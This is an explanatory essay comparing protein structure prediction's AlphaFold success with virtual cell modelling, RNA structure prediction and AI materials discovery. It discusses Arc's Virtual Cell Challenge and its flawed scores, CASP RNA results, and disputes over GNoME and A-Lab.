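An "AlphaFold moment" usually means the point when predictions become good enough to use in place of many experiments, which comes later than an "ImageNet moment". Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes it as passing "the practical usability threshold for biologists", and says this is more important than beating a particular benchmark. Protein structure prediction had its ImageNet moment by 2018 and its AlphaFold moment in 2020.

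### Conditions for an AlphaFold-like success

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi gave three conditions for a problem that would suit DeepMind: a clear measure of success, machine learning as the main difficulty, and plentiful, representative data. Demis Hassabis has said in lectures, including his Nobel lecture of December 2024, that he looks for problems with an enormous number of possible combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. A simulator can replace data because it produces new examples on demand. DeepMind's Go programs, for instance, generated training games by playing against themselves.

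Together, the two lists give five conditions:

- People agree on what a right answer looks like.
- A public score measures progress on answers that the entrants have not seen.
- There are far too many possible answers to try them all.
- Machine learning is the main difficulty.
- Plentiful data cover most of the cases that matter, or an accurate simulator can supply them.

Protein structure prediction met all five conditions by the late 2010s. The third rules out little, since most famous scientific problems meet it. The list also draws heavily on one success and one company's preferences, so it is more useful for identifying what a field lacks than for predicting a breakthrough.

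### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

A virtual cell is a program that predicts how a living cell would respond to a drug, a genetic change or some other disturbance. Drug companies want one because most drugs fail in clinical trials, often because they don't work well enough or have unexpected side effects.

The Arc Institute launched the Virtual Cell Challenge on 26 June 2025, with a top prize of $100,000 and sponsorship from Nvidia and two companies that make equipment for studying cells (Arc Institute, 2025). Yusuf Roohani, one of the organisers, told Chen that CASP had "really formalized" protein structure prediction and that the organisers hoped to do the same for virtual cells. Unlike CASP's organisers, Arc had to make its own data, as Fei-Fei Li's team did for ImageNet.

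The experimenters used CRISPR interference to turn down the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells. They then counted the RNA copies of each gene in about 1,000 cells per experiment to see how active the other genes had become. Entrants received the results for 150 genes to train on. Arc used another 50 for a live leaderboard and kept the last 100 for the final ranking.

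Arc used three scores:

- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether a prediction is closer to the true effect of the right gene than to the effects of other genes.
- The differential expression score (DES) measures whether a program identifies the genes whose activity rises or falls significantly.
- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between predicted and measured activity over all genes.

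Almost every program had a higher mean absolute error (MAE) than a baseline that predicted the average cell. Turning down one gene usually significantly affects only a few dozen of the roughly 20,000 others, so the average is nearly right for most of them, and any attempt to predict the changes risks adding errors.

### How entrants raised their scores

Arc did not penalise entrants for doing worse than the baseline on the MAE, so a team that had given up on that score could make its predictions as inaccurate as it liked if this improved its other two scores.

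The PDS offered a way to benefit from this. It compares a prediction p with the true effect t of each gene j by adding up the differences over all the measured genes g:

d(j) = Σ |p(g) − t(j, g)|

Suppose that turning down gene A raises the activity of two other genes by 4 and 1, while turning down gene B raises them by 1 and 0. A team predicts increases of 1 and 0.5 for gene A. This prediction is a total of 3.5 away from A's true effect but only 0.5 away from B's, so it matches the wrong gene. If the team multiplies the prediction by ten, to 10 and 5, it is 10 away from A's effect and 14 away from B's. It now matches the right gene, although it is much further from A's true effect than before.

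This works because cautious predictions resemble the effects of genes that do very little. If a team multiplies its prediction by a very large number s, the distance becomes:

d(j) = s Σ |p(g)| − Σ sign(p(g)) × t(j, g)

The first term is the same for every gene j, so it does not affect the ranking. The second term depends only on whether the team predicted a rise or a fall for each gene. One team published an analysis of this effect during the contest. Arc replied that the effect was not exactly a bug, and that a team still needed real biological information to do well on the DES.

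Some entrants found ways around that too. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (Chu), a participant describes raising the DES on the training data using only the average of the control cells, while the other two scores stayed at the baseline. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that simple transformations of the data could multiply a team's score, and that transformed random numbers sometimes beat the leading programs. In *virtual cell challenge*, lcmchris recalls that an error in the scoring code made the PDS ignore whether a gene's activity went up or down, until the organisers corrected it partway through.

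More than 1,200 teams submitted results, and over 300 made a final entry. The winner, BioMap Research, combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Its team reported that purely AI-based approaches "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on the DES and MAE. The runner-up noticed that the PDS counted for about twice as much as the DES and designed its program accordingly. The third-place team scaled up its predictions to suit the PDS.

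Older methods and methods that needed less computing also did well in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge. A regression model first described in 1970 led for a while and finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). The team that came 14th used a small model that trained in minutes. One of its members, pablormier, complains in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* of a lack of robust, biologically meaningful measures.

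Arc responded during the contest by adding a second $100,000 prize, for the best average rank across seven measures. Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won it. Arc concluded that programs did not yet consistently beat simple baselines.

### The 2026 round

For 2026 Arc made the task harder and more realistic by asking entrants to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell types they had never seen disturbed. Arc measured responses in six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final test, but gave entrants only data on the cells from before the genes were turned down. Biologists need this kind of prediction because many human cells, such as rare types or diseased cells that will not grow in a dish, are hard to experiment on. Arc also replaced the three scores with a combination of six.

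DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won the Arc virtual cell competition with a score of 0.4399, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.3348. The next six teams were within 0.02 of one another. The leading teams whose methods are known all started from experiments, their own or other laboratories', that had reduced the activity of the same genes in other cells, and then adjusted the results to suit the new cells. This was possible because 298 of the 300 genes in the test already appeared in data on two common cell lines.

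Data seem to have mattered more than the type of program. Illumina (2026) credits its result to its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines. The runners-up were two independent researchers with no laboratory, who cleaned and combined 222 existing datasets from 128 studies. The third-place company had trained a large neural network on over 37 million cells, but it too combined the network's predictions with data from earlier experiments.

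Before deep learning, people also predicted protein structures by starting from a known relative, and the approach has a similar weakness here. Arc found that the ten best programs on the leaderboard made predictions for different cell lines that were too alike, with a similarity between 0.77 and 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real measurements. The programs had learned what cells have in common much better than what makes each type different. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said that they did not yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line.

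On 1 December, a few weeks after the contest's deadline, Google DeepMind published a program aimed at this weakness. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes the program, CellGemma, which learns how each response differs from the average rather than the whole response. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49 per cent of the signal that a perfect program could have found. An average-based baseline recovered 33 per cent, and the best earlier program with similarly broad coverage recovered 31 per cent.

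These tests used existing datasets, so they are weaker evidence than a blind contest would be. But the researchers also used CellGemma to choose compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some of the compounds did so in the laboratory, though the effect varied between cell lines. This laboratory result is closer to what Arc means by usefulness than a high score is.

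Virtual cell projects still lack some of the advantages that AlphaFold had. A protein usually has one main structure to predict. When biologists repeat one of these cell experiments, however, the results often agree only modestly, especially if the gene has a weak effect, so even a perfect program would be tested against noisy results. Most of the data also come from cells that grow easily in a laboratory, but predictions are most needed for cells that don't.

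### RNA structure

RNA is a better test of whether a contest is enough to repeat AlphaFold's success, because CASP has run one for RNA since 2022 with much the same organisers and rules as for proteins. Like a protein, an RNA molecule is a chain that folds into a particular shape, but it has only four kinds of building block instead of 20. *When will RNA get its AlphaFold moment?* (2023) already raised the prospect of an RNA equivalent to AlphaFold's 2020 result, when deep-learning programs that predict a whole RNA structure had just begun to appear.

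According to *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers*, 22 laboratory groups supplied targets for the 2024 round, the largest set so far. The targets included 37 single RNA molecules and 34 others, mostly complexes involving RNA or DNA. No prediction of a previously unseen natural RNA structure had a TM-score above 0.8, a level that indicates a well-defined structure. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* describes the field as being in a "pre-AlphaFold era" and reports no notable improvement on earlier contests.

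Accuracy depended on finding a related structure to use as a template, as it had for proteins before deep learning. CASP reports that deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and that both failed badly without one.

In 2025 another contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, attracted far more people. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 1,700 teams submitted programs, which the organisers tested on 43 unreleased structures. The three best programs did about as well as the winners of the 2024 CASP round. This was progress for automatic methods, which human experts had usually beaten by drawing on published research and their own intuition.

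The winning Kaggle team's program, however, searched for templates and built the structure from them, without using deep learning. The organisers later combined this approach with ideas from other entrants in a model called RNAPro, which beat each of the entrants' programs. They tested it on the same structures after the contest, so the test was not blind.

The most likely obstacle is a shortage of data, because the PDB covers RNA poorly and extra entrants cannot make up for structures that no laboratory has solved. An earlier Kaggle contest, *Ribonanza*, tried to get around the shortage with a cheaper kind of measurement. Researchers treated RNA molecules with chemicals that react more readily with some parts of the chain than others, depending on how it folds. This produced data on 1.1 million sequences, of which 800,000 were for training.

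To make the test fair, the organisers made the final test sequences longer than the training sequences and measured most of them after the contest had begun, so teams had to predict results that did not yet exist. But chemical measurements give only indirect clues to a molecule's shape, and programs cannot learn where each atom sits from them alone.

RNA structures could also be harder to predict for other reasons, such as RNA's flexibility, so the comparison with proteins does not prove that a lack of data is the only problem. In its call for the 2026 round, CASP noted that new deep learning methods were appearing quickly. It asked for RNA structures with no known relatives, which would show whether those methods still depended on templates.

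### GNoME and new materials

DeepMind tried to repeat AlphaFold's success in materials science. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, published by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues in November 2023, introduced GNoME, a neural network for finding new inorganic crystals. Such crystals are used in batteries, solar cells and computer chips. DeepMind again used a focused team and publicized the work, but materials science had no equivalent of CASP to enter.

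GNoME predicts whether a crystal would be stable, meaning that it would not tend to break down into other substances. To judge this, researchers compare its energy with that of the best competing mixture of known materials containing the same elements in the same proportions:

ΔE = E − min Σ xᵢEᵢ

Here E is the crystal's energy per atom, Eᵢ is the energy per atom of material i, and xᵢ is that material's share of the atoms in the mixture. The minimum is over all possible mixtures. If ΔE is zero or negative, no mixture has a lower energy and the crystal counts as stable.

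The team generated candidates by changing known crystals (for example, swapping one element for another) or by trying new combinations of elements. GNoME picked the most promising candidates, and a conventional physics program calculated their energies. The team then added the results to the training data and repeated the process. The physics program was the simulator in Hassabis's criteria.

The team found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 of them were still stable when also compared with the other new crystals. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. DeepMind described the discovery as equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge.

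The strongest evidence in GNoME's favour is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is a little like a CASP test, because the experimenters were not trying to confirm the predictions. But those 736 are only about 0.2 per cent of the 381,000 crystals, and nobody had tried to make most of the others. The matches also do not show that GNoME's predictions were useful to the experimenters.

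In a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that made them unsuitable for products. They also objected to calling compounds "materials" when they had no demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the predicted crystals that other laboratories had made.

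GNoME's developers and their critics were partly answering different questions. The developers had a clear measure of stability, and the critics mostly accepted that many of the crystals could be stable. They disputed the crystals' usefulness, which has no clear measure because it depends on what a material is for, how much it costs and whether anyone can make it.

A second dispute concerned A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that used calculations from DeepMind and a public database to choose materials to make. Its developers reported making about 40 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) examined all of the products and concluded that none was new.

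One common error came from the predictions. The physics calculations were fast enough to supply plenty of data, but they assumed that each element had its own fixed places in the crystal. In real crystals, two similar metals often share the same places at random. A program can therefore list an orderly arrangement as a new compound when the laboratory would produce a known disordered material.

MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in January 2025, had a similar problem. It designs crystals with chosen properties, and the researchers reported making one of its designs in the laboratory. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then showed that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

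Materials scientists have since built public tests. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) describe one, Matbench Discovery, in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*. They found that a program with a low average error can still wrongly label many crystals as stable, because many candidates lie close to the line between stable and unstable. For example, if a crystal's true ΔE is 0.02 electronvolts per atom, an error of 0.03 in the wrong direction makes it look stable. The benchmark therefore scores stability classifications as well as average errors.

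Matbench Discovery scores predictions against calculations, so a program could get a perfect score and still miss disorder in real crystals. In a closer equivalent of CASP, experimenters would withhold their results on newly made materials until the predictions were in. This is possible in principle, because the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run blind tests for crystals of organic molecules since 1999. In December 2025 DeepMind announced plans for an automated laboratory in Britain to make and test materials, which could supply some of the missing experimental checks.

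### Whether contests steer research towards what they can score

One objection to copying CASP is that contests draw effort towards whatever can be scored. The first Virtual Cell Challenge lends some support to this, because skilled teams spent part of their time studying the PDS instead of cells. Even a reliable score covers only part of a subject. Arc tests one kind of experiment, which measures gene activity but not a cell's shape, movement or neighbours. AlQuraishi's warning that focused teams are better at answering questions than asking them also applies to contests.

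Contest organisers reply that people can replace a bad score but have no common way to check a claim without one. Hani Goodarzi, one of Arc's organisers, told Chen that in ordinary publications "everyone is the hero of their own story", which makes it hard to learn what works. Arc argues that the only way to find out how far the field is from a virtual cell "is to measure it in public". CASP's record supports this, since its scores exposed the ideas that Moult called duds.

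Arc's own record is also fairly good evidence for the reply. Entrants exposed the problems with the 2025 scores within months, and Arc changed the scoring for the next round. Materials scientists had no shared test of whether GNoME's crystals were new and useful, so a few specialists had to check samples by hand after the publicity was over.

However, a replacement score can also be flawed. In the leaderboard experiments of the 2026 cell contest, turning down a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others significantly, but Illumina's program predicted about 500. Biologists often use lists of affected genes to decide what to study next, so most of their follow-up work would go to genes that had not really changed. A program with this fault could still win by a wide margin under the new scores.

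The reply also does not address questions that nobody knows how to score. If funders and students follow the contests, those questions may get less attention, as Koch and Peterson argue happened in AI research. No one seems to have measured whether this is happening in cell biology. The danger would be greater if contest rankings decided who received grants, but neither CASP's nor Arc's rankings do.

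### The checklist applied

The table compares the three fields with protein structure prediction as it was in 2020.

| | Protein structure, 2020 | Virtual cells | RNA structure | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answer | Yes, for most single proteins | Partly, because repeated experiments often disagree | Yes, for molecules with one main shape | For stability, but not for usefulness |
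| Public score on unseen answers | CASP | Arc's contest, with scores still under revision | CASP and Kaggle | Mainly for calculated stability |
| Too many possible answers to try | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine learning the main difficulty | Yes | Doubtful, as better measurements also matter | Doubtful, as structures are scarce | No, as making and identifying crystals is also hard |
| Representative data or an accurate simulator | Yes | Few data on the cells of most interest | Too few structures | A fast simulator that neglects disorder |
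| What people copied from AlphaFold or CASP | | The contest, with a purpose-built dataset | The contest, and later large datasets | The focused team and the publicity |
| Result so far | Accuracy close to experiment | Programs that rely heavily on responses measured in other cells | Good models mainly where a template exists | Many candidates, with their novelty and usefulness in dispute |
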